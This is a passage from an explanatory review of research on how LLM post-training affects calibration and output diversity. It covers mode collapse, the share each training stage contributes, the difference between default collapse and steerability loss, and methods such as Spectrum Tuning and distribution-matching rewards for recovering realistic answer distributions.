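| Habermas (opinions) | 0.069 → 0.239 | 0.050 → 0.198 | 0.084 → 0.055 |
| World Values Survey | 0.015 → 0.223 | 0.020 → 0.191 | 0.012 → 0.024 |
| Number Game | 0.029 → 0.163 | 0.026 → 0.108 | 0.024 → 0.017 |
| Preferred chatbot reply | 0.041 → 0.194 | 0.046 → 0.189 | 0.075 → 0.049 |
| Flight | 0.040 → 0.271 | 0.035 → 0.228 | 0.070 → 0.038 |

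Post-training made calibration worse in all ten comparisons for Gemma and Qwen, typically by a factor of four or more. For Llama, it improved calibration on four of the five tasks.

Better calibration didn't always mean better predictions. On the Habermas task, the post-trained Llama had a lower ECE than its base model, but it was right slightly less often (19.0% against 20.2%) and had a higher loss on people's real answers. On the Number Game, both its accuracy and loss improved. Llama was not an exception on distribution matching, where post-training moved it further from the target on six of the seven datasets in the same paper.

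Sorensen and colleagues don't explain why the families differ, so any explanation is conjecture. The simplest is that post-training sharpened Llama's probabilities less than Gemma's or Qwen's. When the researchers asked for many valid answers to the same request, without giving examples, about 30% of the post-trained Llama's valid answers were distinct, compared with about 5% for Gemma and Qwen. This fits the calibration results but doesn't explain why Llama's probabilities were sharpened less.

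Llama's base model also had more room for improvement. Its average ECE over the five tasks was 0.053, compared with 0.039 for Gemma and 0.035 for Qwen. If it was underconfident, mild sharpening would have brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. The ECE can't confirm this, because it doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

Another possible explanation is the amount or type of reinforcement learning. Qwen3's training ended with reinforcement learning, and both Qwen3 and Gemma 3 are newer than Llama 3.1, so their developers may have trained them more heavily on tasks with a single correct answer. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that over-optimization on such tasks is one reason post-trained models adapt poorly to examples in general. But DPO was enough to damage calibration in Mistral, so a lack of heavy reinforcement learning wouldn't by itself explain why Llama's calibration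 improved. The models also differ in size and pretraining data. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared models that handle both images and text before and after fine-tuning, and found no consistent change in calibration.

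## Is this the same as mode collapse, and which training stage causes it?

Mode collapse is only one way a model can miss a target distribution. In open models whose developers released a checkpoint from each training stage, the output distribution starts to narrow during supervised fine-tuning and usually narrows further during preference training. Each stage's share of the narrowing varies a lot between models.

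### When collapse is an error

Collapse is an error only if the target distribution is spread out. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.99. If the target gives no answer more than 0.70, the model's top answer is at least 0.29 too high, so the TV distance is at least 0.29. If the target is five equally likely options, the distance is at least 0.79. If a question has one right answer, the target gives that answer a probability of 1, and a collapsed model may be exactly right.

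A model can get the proportions wrong without mode collapse. If it turns 70/30 into 30/70, the entropy is still right. Similarly, the simulated Democrats overstated their liking for books, but their answers covered the whole scale.

Many people also use the term more loosely to mean a loss of variety compared with the model before post-training. *Generative AI mode collapse* defines it this way. Collapse in this sense can bring a model closer to the human distribution. If a base model splits 50/50 where people split 70/30, and post-training moves it to 70/30, entropy falls from 1.00 bits to 0.88 while TV distance falls from 0.20 to zero. Some of the models that Skobelev and colleagues tested on programming problems started out more varied than human programmers. So a study that finds less variety after post-training still needs human data or a known target to show that the match got worse.

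### Confident about its own text

Li and colleagues found that post-trained models' probabilities were extremely concentrated only when the models continued their own writing. The post-trained model's most likely token then had an average probability of nearly 0.9. The base model's averaged well below 0.7, whether it was continuing its own text or a person's. If collapse fully explained why post-trained models predict human text worse, their probabilities should be more concentrated than the base model's on human text too.

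On human text, the post-trained models spread probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did, but ranked the correct word lower. At least part of their loss in prediction therefore comes from a poor match to human text rather than from low entropy or mode collapse.

The gap between 0.9 and 0.7 grows quickly over a sentence. If every top token had a probability of 0.9, the model would pick the top token ten times in a row 35% of the time. At 0.7, it would do so 3% of the time.

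### The same sentences in most answers

This concentration makes whole passages recur. Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts, such as a request to explain the differences between Python and JavaScript. They chose sampling settings that gave the base and post-trained models a similar variety of short phrases overall. Even so, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in 60% of the post-trained model's answers on average, almost twice the base model's share. About a quarter of the post-trained model's answers shared a 25-word sequence, roughly the length of a sentence.

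The repeated passages also tended to come in the same order. The researchers aligned the 100 answers with a program biologists use to compare genetic sequences, then marked passages of at least 30 characters that recurred at the same position in at least 20% of the answers. They call these passages *anchor spans*. In the post-trained model's answers, the spans formed something like an outline, with freer text in between. The overlap was greatest near the beginning and end, much as in janus's stories that wandered and then returned to their usual conclusion.

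Li and colleagues suggest that these outlines are useful because a model can't prepare for its next paragraph if it can't predict it. Writing long, coherent answers may therefore require losing some randomness. As evidence, they trained a simple predictor on each model's internal state and found that it predicted the next few tokens more accurately for the post-trained model. But this would be true of any model that writes more predictable text, whether or not it plans ahead.

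Part of the difference in repetition may also come from the task. A base model given a bare question may continue with a forum thread or another question, so its 100 continuations would share few sentences even if the answers among them were similar.

### Different people or uncertain people?

A model can match a population's overall answers and still misrepresent the people in it. Suppose 70% of people always answer "yes" to a question and 30% always answer "no". The overall split would be the same if every person answered "yes" with 70% probability. But if each person were asked twice, everyone in the first population would repeat their answer, while only 58% of people in the second would be expected to.

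Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used this idea to compare models with human data. They simulated 150 people and asked each one twice which colour they associate with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". Their score measures the gap between how much two people's answers differ and how much one person's two answers differ. Real people scored 15.82, and no model came near that.

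In a second test, people and models answered questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. From the answers, the researchers estimated the probability that a population holds more than one concept of each word. For people, it was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored much lower, and they generally showed no more disagreement about politicians than about animals.

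Preference training lowered the colour score by an average of 0.495, which is only about 3% of the human score, so most of the shortfall on colours existed before preference training. It had a more substantial effect on the probability of multiple concepts, which fell by an average of 0.079, or about eight percentage points. Both effects were statistically significant, though preference training had the opposite effect on the Gemma models in some high-temperature runs.

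This design comes closer than most to isolating preference training, because the comparison models had usually already been through supervised fine-tuning. But four of the five pairs used AI-generated preferences. The fifth pair was Llama 2 and its chat version, which did have RLHF, but the researchers excluded the base model because it gave so many invalid answers. The study therefore has no usable before-and-after comparison for human feedback. Two of the pairs also compare separate fine-tunings of the same base model, so their supervised examples differ as well as their preference training.

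### What RLHF adds to supervised fine-tuning

To separate the effects of the training stages, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compares the variety of outputs from models fine-tuned with different methods. Besides supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, it includes *best-of-N*, which draws several answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. Best-of-N uses the reward model without any reinforcement learning.

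A model can lose variety among its answers to one prompt or between its answers to different prompts. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced both kinds of variety, according to a later study, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). A model loses the first kind when its answers to a survey question go from a 70/30 split to 100/0, while the model that ended every story with a wedding party had lost the second.

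Measurements within a single RLHF run support the same conclusion. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recorded a continuous decline in the entropy of responses during training. Differences in supervised fine-tuning can't explain the decline, because all the measurements come from the same run. But the training included tasks with known right answers, where lower entropy may partly reflect fewer mistakes. Compared with ordinary training, the researchers' own modified method left less variety on tasks that had a known answer to check against and more on tasks judged without one.

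RLHF narrows a model's outputs, but that doesn't show how much of the total narrowing it causes. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect next-token variety differently from the variety of whole outputs, so the answer depends partly on which kind of variety a study measures. Karouzos and colleagues note that earlier research had attributed the loss of variety in stories to DPO, in creative tasks to the reward step, and in reasoning to supervised fine-tuning.

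### One model at each stage of training

The developers of OLMo 2 released a version of the model after each training stage, so Jang and colleagues could repeat their test of five stated target distributions on every version. For comparison, giving every answer equally often would score 0.18, and always giving the most likely answer would score 0.54.

| OLMo 2 7B | Mean TV distance | Change |
|---|---|---|
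| Base | 0.236 | |
| After SFT | 0.321 | +0.085 |
| After DPO | 0.411 | +0.090 |
| After RLVR | 0.442 | +0.031 |

SFT accounted for 41% of the total increase here, and DPO for 44%. The versions ranked in the same order in a second run with a different random seed.

Supervised fine-tuning alone can do this much damage. Mistral's error rose by 0.25 without any reported RLHF, more than OLMo 2's did over all three stages.

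A long period of extra training isn't enough on its own to disturb a model's probabilities. It matters that the training turns the model into an assistant. Jang and colleagues checked this by testing Qwen2.5-Coder, which its developers made by training the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions more tokens of material that wasn't instructions and answers. Its error was 0.168, slightly lower than the base model's 0.203, while the ordinary post-trained Qwen2.5 had an error of 0.540.

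The researchers also created intermediate models by calculating how much post-training had changed each weight and adding a fraction of that change to the base model. A fraction of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the post-trained model, and 1.25 exaggerates the change. All versions received the same prompt, in the base model's format, so prompt differences can't explain the results.

| Fraction of the change | OLMo 2 (SFT only): TV distance | OLMo 2: probability of favourite answer | Qwen2.5: TV distance | Qwen2.5: probability of favourite answer |
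|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.395 | 0.198 | 0.588 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.404 | 0.248 | 0.609 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.431 | 0.291 | 0.635 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.456 | 0.379 | 0.702 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.477 | 0.459 | 0.849 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.550 | 0.519 | 0.947 |

The error grows fairly steadily. Between the base and post-trained Qwen, the error and the probability of the model's most likely answer both rise by 0.26. For OLMo 2, both rise by 0.08. The two increases match less closely in the intermediate rows, but the overall pattern is what we would expect if collapse caused nearly all the added error. Collapse and bad matching are close to being the same problem on stated targets, though Li and colleagues' results suggest that they aren't on ordinary text.

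### The same recipe with different examples

Karouzos and colleagues used the newer Olmo 3, whose developers built several assistants from one 7-billion-parameter base model. Two of them, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, each with different data. Six others, called RL-Zero, had only the reinforcement learning stage (RLVR).

The researchers collected 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, programs and conversations about contested values. They measured variety as the average distance between the answers' embeddings, so answers that differ only in wording should count as similar. The table shows how many percentage points each training stage added to or removed from this variety, with the base model's variety set at 100%.

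| Model | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average) | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

DPO therefore removed nearly six times as much variety from one model as from the other. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to how much variety SFT had left. DPO learns from the contrast between a preferred and a rejected answer. In a model that has already collapsed, the two tend to be alike, so training on them changes the model little. Instruct still had a range of answers when DPO began, and DPO removed the less preferred ones. On short news summaries, DPO reduced Instruct's variety from 0.282 to 0.083.

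The difference in SFT probably comes from the training examples. Think was trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes part of the usual loss of diversity to small, curated datasets, from which a model learns the dominant patterns and neglects the rare ones. Think's dataset is too large for size to be the problem, but millions of examples from two related models can still lack variety.

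The −38 for Instruct includes a partial recovery, because its developers started its SFT from Think after SFT rather than from the base model. By then, 62% of the variety had gone, and the new examples brought a good part of it back. That a second round of SFT made a collapsed model more varied is strong evidence that SFT has no fixed effect on variety. However, the two sets of examples differ in more than their number of sources. For instance, Instruct's set leaves out the written reasoning and adds examples of using software tools.

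Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, which could itself be the cause of its low variety. Karouzos and colleagues made Think skip this step and report that its variety didn't recover, but their own results for summaries show an increase. Skipping the reasoning doubled variety on summaries of Reddit posts from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and also raised it on both sets of news summaries. Summary quality fell sharply on at least one of those sets, so the added variety may largely consist of bad summaries. On conversations about contested values, variety rose only slightly, from 0.091 to 0.102.

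RL-Zero's 93% suggests that reinforcement learning does little harm when it starts from a base model. But it isn't a test of RLHF, because these models learned mostly from rewards for things like correct mathematics and working code. They weren't rewarded for writing better stories, and a judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time. The 93% is also an average. On ordinary open-ended requests, three of the six RL-Zero models lost roughly half their variety, while a version trained longer on code lost almost none.

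### Different words for the same story

In 2023, one commenter objected that token entropy would miss the sameness of a model's poems. The Olmo 3 results support his objection. Alongside the embeddings, Karouzos and colleagues measured how many different words and short phrases the answers contained. On story prompts, this variety of wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. By another measure, the base model's 16 stories were equivalent to about seven distinct ones, and Think's to fewer than three.

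Researchers who count words could therefore conclude that post-training increased variety, while those who compare meanings would find a collapse in the same stories.

Embeddings can also miss differences between answers. In the conversations about contested values, Think lost 78% of its variety by this measure, one of the largest drops. Yet a classifier that checks whether one answer contradicts another still found more contradiction than agreement among Think's answers. The answers may have kept opposing views but expressed them in similar prose, or they may just have been inconsistent. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell which, and they didn't compare the mix of views with what people believe.

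### When the lost variety was mistakes

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 base model got about 8.5 of its 16 attempts right, and the rest were wrong in various ways. Think got about 15 right, so its answers would have become more alike even if it had kept every correct way of solving each problem.

Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects by measuring variety again among correct answers only. If the drop in variety disappears, the model has mainly stopped making mistakes, but if it remains, the model has also narrowed the range of good answers.

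| Task | Share of the drop that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | less than 10% |

Both sides of the argument about diversity are partly right. Nearly all the narrowing on HumanEval came from removing failed programs, but most of the narrowing on precise instructions came from removing acceptable answers.

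If 30% of people answer "no" to a survey question, a model that stops answering "no" hasn't corrected an error. On mathematics and code, however, an unknown part of the lost variety comes from better accuracy, so large losses there are weak evidence of how badly a model would reproduce opinions.

### How much of the loss belongs to RLHF?

Preference training caused less than half of the net loss in each of these three lineages. DPO caused 44% of the added error in OLMo 2, 35% of the lost variety in Olmo 3 Instruct and about 6% in Olmo 3 Think. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss in both Olmo 3 models and nearly as much as DPO in OLMo 2.

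These shares come from two different measures, and neither share is a property of the method itself, because each stage's effect depends on what the earlier stages left. Jang and colleagues make the same point about OLMo 2, where the figures show where the damage builds up, not what each stage would do alone. Measuring each stage's separate effect would require training the same base model with every combination of stages, including preference training without SFT.

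Open developers often use DPO instead of RLHF for preference training because it is simpler. The two methods share an objective but may not produce the same result. DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, and Karouzos and colleagues cite research in which it shifted probability towards answers that nobody had intended to encourage. The 44% figure for DPO in OLMo 2 could therefore be too high or too low for RLHF.

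There is less evidence on RLHF itself, and it is mixed. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduces variety. RLHF also made two supervised models overstate their confidence even more. Text-davinci-003 matched Americans' opinions much worse than text-davinci-002, which had only supervised tuning, but on random numbers text-davinci-002 collapsed and text-davinci-003 did not. RLHF can clearly narrow a model's output, but collapse can happen without it, and nobody has measured how much RLHF contributes to collapse in a current assistant.

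Nearly all the stage-by-stage evidence comes from models with about 7 billion parameters. Larger models may respond differently, as the post-trained Llama 3.1 did when it forecast epidemics. Outsiders can't compare the leading closed models before and after post-training, because the developers don't release the base versions. OpenAI's two calibration graphs for GPT-4 are a rare exception that allows this comparison, but they omit the stages in between.

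## Is the lost distribution erased or hidden, and can it be recovered?

Much of the lost distribution seems to be hidden rather than erased. A little further training, or sometimes just a different prompt, can bring a post-trained model close to the target distribution again on questions with a short list of possible answers. The model's ability to predict ordinary text recovers less completely.

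The remedy depends on whether the distribution is hidden or erased. If a model still has the information that 30% of people answer "no" but never gives that answer, a better prompt may be enough. If training has erased the information, the model has to learn it again from data.

### A changed default or a lost ability

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes two problems. In *default collapse*, a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't ask for any in particular. In *steerability loss*, the model gets worse at expressing another perspective on request. A model can have either problem without the other. For example, a model that always answers "yes" by default has lost an ability only if it also fails to answer "no" when the prompt asks for the view of somebody who disagrees.

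To see how the two develop, they trained models to take one side on questions from CDEval, a set of everyday dilemmas about six dimensions of cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. Each question offers two reasonable actions, one for each side. For every dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, for a total of twelve runs per model. They then tested the copies on questions left out of the training, including all those about work and family.

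The experiments used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. All three methods made the favoured side the default. The models could follow either side on request at first, but they got steadily worse at following the other one. When they failed, they chose the favoured action whichever side the prompt described. In both RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty led to a greater loss of this ability after the same number of steps.

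The loss appeared later when the models answered in their own words than when they picked from a list. Some models that no longer picked the other side's action could still argue for it, so part of the early loss was specific to the multiple-choice format.

The set-up is deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues don't claim that it describes commercial assistants, whose training combines many aims. One of their starting models, GPT-4.1 mini, was a commercial assistant that OpenAI had already post-trained, and it could still take either side of these questions. The experiment is good evidence that RLHF and the other methods *can* cause steerability loss, but weak evidence about how much of it ordinary post-training causes.

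### Can't or won't?

A model that fails to give the other side's answer may be unable to identify that answer, or it may be able to identify it and still not give it. To distinguish these cases, Dierking and colleagues described one side to the model and asked which of the two actions expressed it. A model passed a question only if it chose correctly for both sides.

Recognition fell at about the same rate as steerability, and it also failed on most of the questions where steering failed. Only a smaller group fitted the "won't" description, with recognition succeeding where steering failed.

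But "can't" may be too strong. Random guessing would pass about a quarter of the questions, yet the final Llama 3.1 models passed almost none. They most likely did worse than chance because they kept choosing the favoured action regardless of the question, which could hide knowledge they still have.

Dierking and colleagues then trained those final Llama models only on recognition questions with the correct answers for both sides. After a small number of updates, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% on the test questions, while the models mostly kept their one-sided default. This quick recovery suggests that the earlier training hadn't erased the models' information about individualism.

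The experiment covered only one model family. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so part of the recovery may come from practice with that style of prompt. The experiment also doesn't prove that failing to recognize the other side's answer caused the loss of steerability.

Even full steerability wouldn't give a model the right proportions, because the researcher would have to supply them. For example, a researcher who already knows that the public splits 70/30 can ask for a supporter in 70% of calls and an opponent in the rest.

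### Asking for several answers at once

The easiest remedy changes only the prompt. Zhang and colleagues, who attribute mode collapse to raters' preference for familiar text, call their version *Verbalized Sampling*. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, instead of a single joke. Software can then sample one according to the stated probabilities. The method relies on models being better at describing distributions than at sampling from them.

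In creative writing, outputs from Verbalized Sampling were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct prompting. Zhang and colleagues report no loss of factual accuracy or safety, and more capable models tended to benefit more.

The increase in variety from Verbalized Sampling may not come from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method, on simple questions, with a plain request for all the answers. With up to 50 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 90% of the possible answers and Verbalized Sampling covered 84%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the plain request covered 89% and Verbalized Sampling covered 90%.

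For a simulated survey, though, the probabilities are essential, because a list containing "yes" and "no" covers every answer but gives no proportions. The method therefore depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are. In the small Qwen model that Arabi and colleagues tested, they were as inaccurate as the model's draws.

### Training on many samples of each distribution

Spectrum Tuning, the method that Sorensen and colleagues propose, changes the model instead. It is supervised fine-tuning on data that contain real variety:

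1. Collect tasks with many valid outputs, such as one person's answers to a survey, poems in a given form, or draws from a random process. The collection has more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, some of which the researchers kept for testing.
2. Write a description of one task, followed by many of its outputs in random order. If an output answers a question, the question comes just before it.
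3. Train the model to predict the outputs, using the ordinary pretraining loss. The description and the questions don't count towards the loss.
4. Leave out the description 20% of the time, and in those cases don't count the first output either, since the model has nothing to predict it from.
5. Go through the data only once, so that the model can't lower its loss by memorizing particular outputs.

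Training on the first output teaches the model to spread its probability, because any of the many outputs that fit the description could come first. Training on the later outputs teaches it to adjust its probabilities based on the earlier ones. If a person's first ten answers show distrust of every institution, the eleventh probably will too.

Sorensen and colleagues normally apply Spectrum Tuning to a base model, but they also tried applying it to the post-trained one. The table gives averages over three model families. Both losses are relative to Spectrum Tuning from a base model, and the last column is the number of distinct valid answers in 100 attempts when the prompt contains only a description.

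| Model | JS divergence | Loss, multiple choice | Loss, free text | Distinct valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.083 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 5.8 |
| Post-trained | 0.228 | 2.62 | 1.30 | 11.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning from base | 0.069 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 36.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning from post-trained | 0.069 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 33.4 |

Models trained with Spectrum Tuning from base weights matched the target distribution better than base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in 1. Slightly more than half of the improvement came from the artificial urn problems. Without them, the average JS divergence falls only from 0.082 to 0.075, so the method is only slightly more accurate than the base model on human opinions and judgements.

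Its larger benefit is that it makes the model usable. The tuned models assigned more than 90% of their probability to valid answers, far more than base models did. Ordinary post-trained models assigned slightly more, but their distributions were narrow.

The choice of data matters more than the format. Sorensen and colleagues got a divergence of 0.086 when they trained on their own varied data, and 0.111, higher than the base model's, when they trained on the same amount of data from tasks that test knowledge and ability, in the same format. The divergence also rose, to 0.103, when training counted only the last output in each sequence. The model then never has to predict an output from the description alone, as it must for a survey question with no examples.

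Spectrum-tuned models, however, don't make very good assistants. They score about as well as their base models on general tests, and usually worse than ordinary post-trained models. They often ignore precise requests such as "in five words". The usual method also requires the base model's weights, which developers of closed models rarely release.

### Rewarding the right proportions

Preference training could in principle produce the right distribution if its reward changed. More human ratings wouldn't be enough because, as Skobelev and colleagues point out, even a perfect estimate of raters' preferences would include their taste for conventional text.

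Arabi and colleagues instead reward a model for sampling from the distribution it has been told to follow. They use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that draws a group of answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Giving the whole group a single score for how well its proportions match the target would teach the model nothing, because every answer's reward would equal the average.

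Their solution gives each answer a reward equal to twice the difference between its target probability and its frequency among the other answers in the group. Suppose the target is 70% "yes" and 30% "no", and a group of 64 contains 60 "yes" answers and 4 "no" answers. For each "yes", 59 of the other 63 answers are also "yes", so its reward is 2 × (0.70 − 0.937), or about −0.47. For each "no", 3 of the other 63 are also "no", so its reward is 2 × (0.30 − 0.048), or about +0.50. Training therefore makes "no" more common until the proportions are nearly right.

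The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model this way for about an hour on one graphics processor. They measured *excess TV*, the TV distance beyond what a perfect sampler would produce by chance in the same number of draws. The table covers 100 targets from types of distribution that didn't appear in training. MMLU tests knowledge, and IFEval tests how precisely a model follows instructions.

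| Method | Excess TV | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reward for matching proportions | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Supervised training did better than training with the reward on distributions of a familiar type, but it badly damaged the model's other abilities. Training with the reward caused no measurable damage in this run, though it left a good deal of error. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, it reduced the model's probability of heads from 68% to 4%, which is still eight times the correct value.

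In a second experiment by Arabi and colleagues, training on urn problems and on survey questions from many countries removed 80% to 92% of the excess error on new questions of the same kinds. It also removed 61% to 72% of the excess error on the survey about books, which the training hadn't included. MMLU scores fell by 2.1 points.

They also removed the stated proportions from the new questions, so that the model had to work them out from the contents of the urn or the respondent's country. The error still fell by 56% to 69%. This is their most relevant result for real-world distributions, because copying can't explain it. But it doesn't show how much the model knew beforehand, since the training prompts stated how people in various countries had answered other questions.

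### Rewards that aim at a different split

Other methods rescale the reward so that the model keeps giving several good answers, but they don't necessarily aim to match real-world frequencies. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives. At the optimum, two answers are equally likely when r + β ln π_ref is the same for both. For example, if the reference model gives "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, both answers have the same reward, and β is 0.1, then adding 0.085 to the reward for "no" makes the split 50/50. They report more diversity with no loss of quality on language tasks and molecule design.

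Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by its frequency in the group, so a rare answer receives a larger reward each time it appears. Their analysis shows that each answer's share of the output becomes proportional to its original reward. Two answers with equal rewards again end up at 50/50, and the split would be 70/30 if somebody set the rewards to 0.7 and 0.3.

An even split is a sensible aim when a chemist wants to see every promising molecule, but it misrepresents a survey in which people split 70/30.

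Dierking and colleagues let the developer choose the mix. They add a second penalty to the RLHF objective, which grows as the shares of different views in the model's answers move away from a prescribed distribution q. If β is the weight of the usual KL penalty and λ the weight of the new one (they use the inverse of each), the best share for each view s is

p(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(β/(β+λ)) × q(s)^(λ/(β+λ)),

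where p_RLHF is the share that ordinary RLHF would give. The result is a compromise between the two distributions, and a larger λ moves it towards the prescribed one. Among replies that express the same view, the probabilities stay exactly as RLHF would have left them relative to one another, so the model can still learn to write better replies.

In the earlier example, a reward advantage of 1 at β = 0.1 turned 70/30 into 99.998/0.002. With the new penalty and a prescribed split of 70/30, the optimum is 85/15 at λ = 1 and 72/28 at λ = 10. When the reference model already matches the prescribed split, as it does here, the new penalty preserves the mix of views as well as a KL penalty with coefficient β + λ would, but without restricting the wording.

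In the practical version, one language model selects the prompts that call for a range of views, and another rates the position each answer takes. To save computing, Dierking and colleagues pool the ratings over all these prompts and compare only the pooled distribution with the target. This makes the requirement looser, because a model could meet a pooled 70/30 target by always answering "yes" to 70 questions and "no" to 30 others. That may suit an assistant that should express a mix of views overall, but it wouldn't reproduce the split on any one survey question.

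They have run only a preliminary test, in two settings with a small Llama model. In both settings, training concentrated the answers on the rewarded side of one cultural dimension and moved the mix of answers on another dimension closer to its target.

These methods can target real-world proportions only if someone supplies the target distribution or equivalent rewards. Spectrum Tuning needs only samples from many distributions, and then relies on information already in the model for new distributions.

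### Retraining that failed and retraining that worked

Li and colleagues gave base and RLHF models the same extra training on ordinary text, and the RLHF models stayed worse at predicting it. This suggests that post-training does lasting damage. But the damage seems easy to undo in Spectrum Tuning, where training from post-trained weights led to the same JS divergence (0.069) as training from base weights.

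Both can be true because the measures require different things. For the JS divergence, Sorensen and colleagues looked only at the valid answers, at most seven, and rescaled their probabilities, so a model needs to get only a few ratios right to do well. Predicting text means ranking tens of thousands of tokens in every new context, and small errors add up over a passage.

Where the two studies measured similar things, their results roughly agree. After Spectrum Tuning, models that started from post-trained weights had a 5% higher loss on free text than models that started from base weights. If the better model had a perplexity of 10, the other's would be about 11.2. Before tuning, the post-trained models' loss was 30% higher, so the method removed about five sixths of the gap.

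The training data probably matter too. A typical document gives only one continuation for each context, so a model learns little from it about how widely continuations vary. Spectrum Tuning puts many outputs of the same process side by side. Applying each study's training to the other's models would help separate the effect of the data from that of the model family, since the studies differed in both.

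The equal divergence is evidence that the distributions were hidden, because the test datasets came from sources that the training didn't use. A model that had lost information about how different groups of Americans feel about books couldn't have relearned it from the training examples. But part of the recovery may have come from the model learning only that people usually disagree, which would spread its answers more evenly and bring them closer to most of the targets.

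The remaining 5% doesn't prove that anything was erased, because the post-trained weights may just need longer training.

### Does acting require a narrower future?

Li and colleagues suspect that no training method can fully avoid the loss. They argue that an agent (a model that writes or acts towards a goal) must be able to predict its own next steps, while a good predictor of text must preserve all the uncertainty in what other people write, and that a model of fixed size can't do both equally well.

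Predictability helps a model write long replies. If each token has a 0.1% chance of taking a reply off course, a 1,000-token reply has a 63% chance of going off course at least once, and later tokens then build on the mistake. Planning is also pointless if chance decides everything that follows. Reinforcement learning starts from a base model whose continuations vary widely, so the safest way to earn a reward is to reuse phrases that have earned one before. On this account, these phrases become the fixed passages that recur across a post-trained model's answers.

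The argument explains why a reply should become predictable once it is under way, but not why every reply should follow the same outline. A writer can choose a plot at random and then stick to it. Choosing among 1,000 equally likely outlines takes about 10 bits of randomness. A base model with a perplexity of 10 averages about 3.3 bits per token, or about 1,660 bits over 500 tokens. An agent could eliminate more than 99% of this randomness and still produce 1,000 different outlines.

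*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) does something like this by telling the model during training that it is, for example, "role 3", and rewarding answers that differ from those of the other roles, provided that they are good enough. The role number determines which kind of answer to give, so the model can give that kind consistently. Out of 100 requests to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, while the original Qwen3-8B gave 18. The trained model's average score on seven tests of general ability was also 10.3 percentage points higher. These results show that a model can give more varied answers without losing general ability. They don't show that it names each shade as often as people do, because the shade test had no target distribution.

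The claim about a model's fixed size is harder to test. Predicting what other people write is a different task from deciding what to write oneself, and a model can often tell from the context which one it is being asked to do. The Llama models that Dierking and colleagues retrained favored one side by default but could still follow the other on request. Arabi and colleagues made a model sample much more accurately with little or no loss of general ability. Neither experiment needed a larger model, though both used short lists of answers, where the two tasks should conflict least.

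The question remains open for long text. None of these studies has produced a model that predicts arbitrary documents as well as its base model and helps users as well as an ordinary post-trained model. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the tension between these two goals may be fundamental, in which case developers would need separate models. Li and colleagues suggest a system that calls a base model for predictions and a post-trained model for actions.

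### When narrowing is wanted

Narrowing the distribution makes an assistant better at answering questions with one right answer. If 30% of the texts that mention a country's capital name the wrong city, an assistant that answered in the same proportions would be wrong 30% of the time.

A survey simulator has to reproduce how often people hold each view, including factual errors when the researcher wants to study them. If it simulates the public taking a geography quiz, it should name the wrong capital about as often as the public does. A 30% probability on a wrong answer can therefore be a fault in an assistant but a requirement in a simulator, and we can't tell which from the distribution alone.

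Many requests fall in between. An assistant asked for a recipe can reasonably have a usual suggestion, as long as it changes that suggestion when it learns the user is vegan. Dierking and colleagues accept a narrow default as a starting point that context can override. For such an assistant, losing steerability is a much more serious defect than a collapsed default, because a user who wants something different then has no way to get it.

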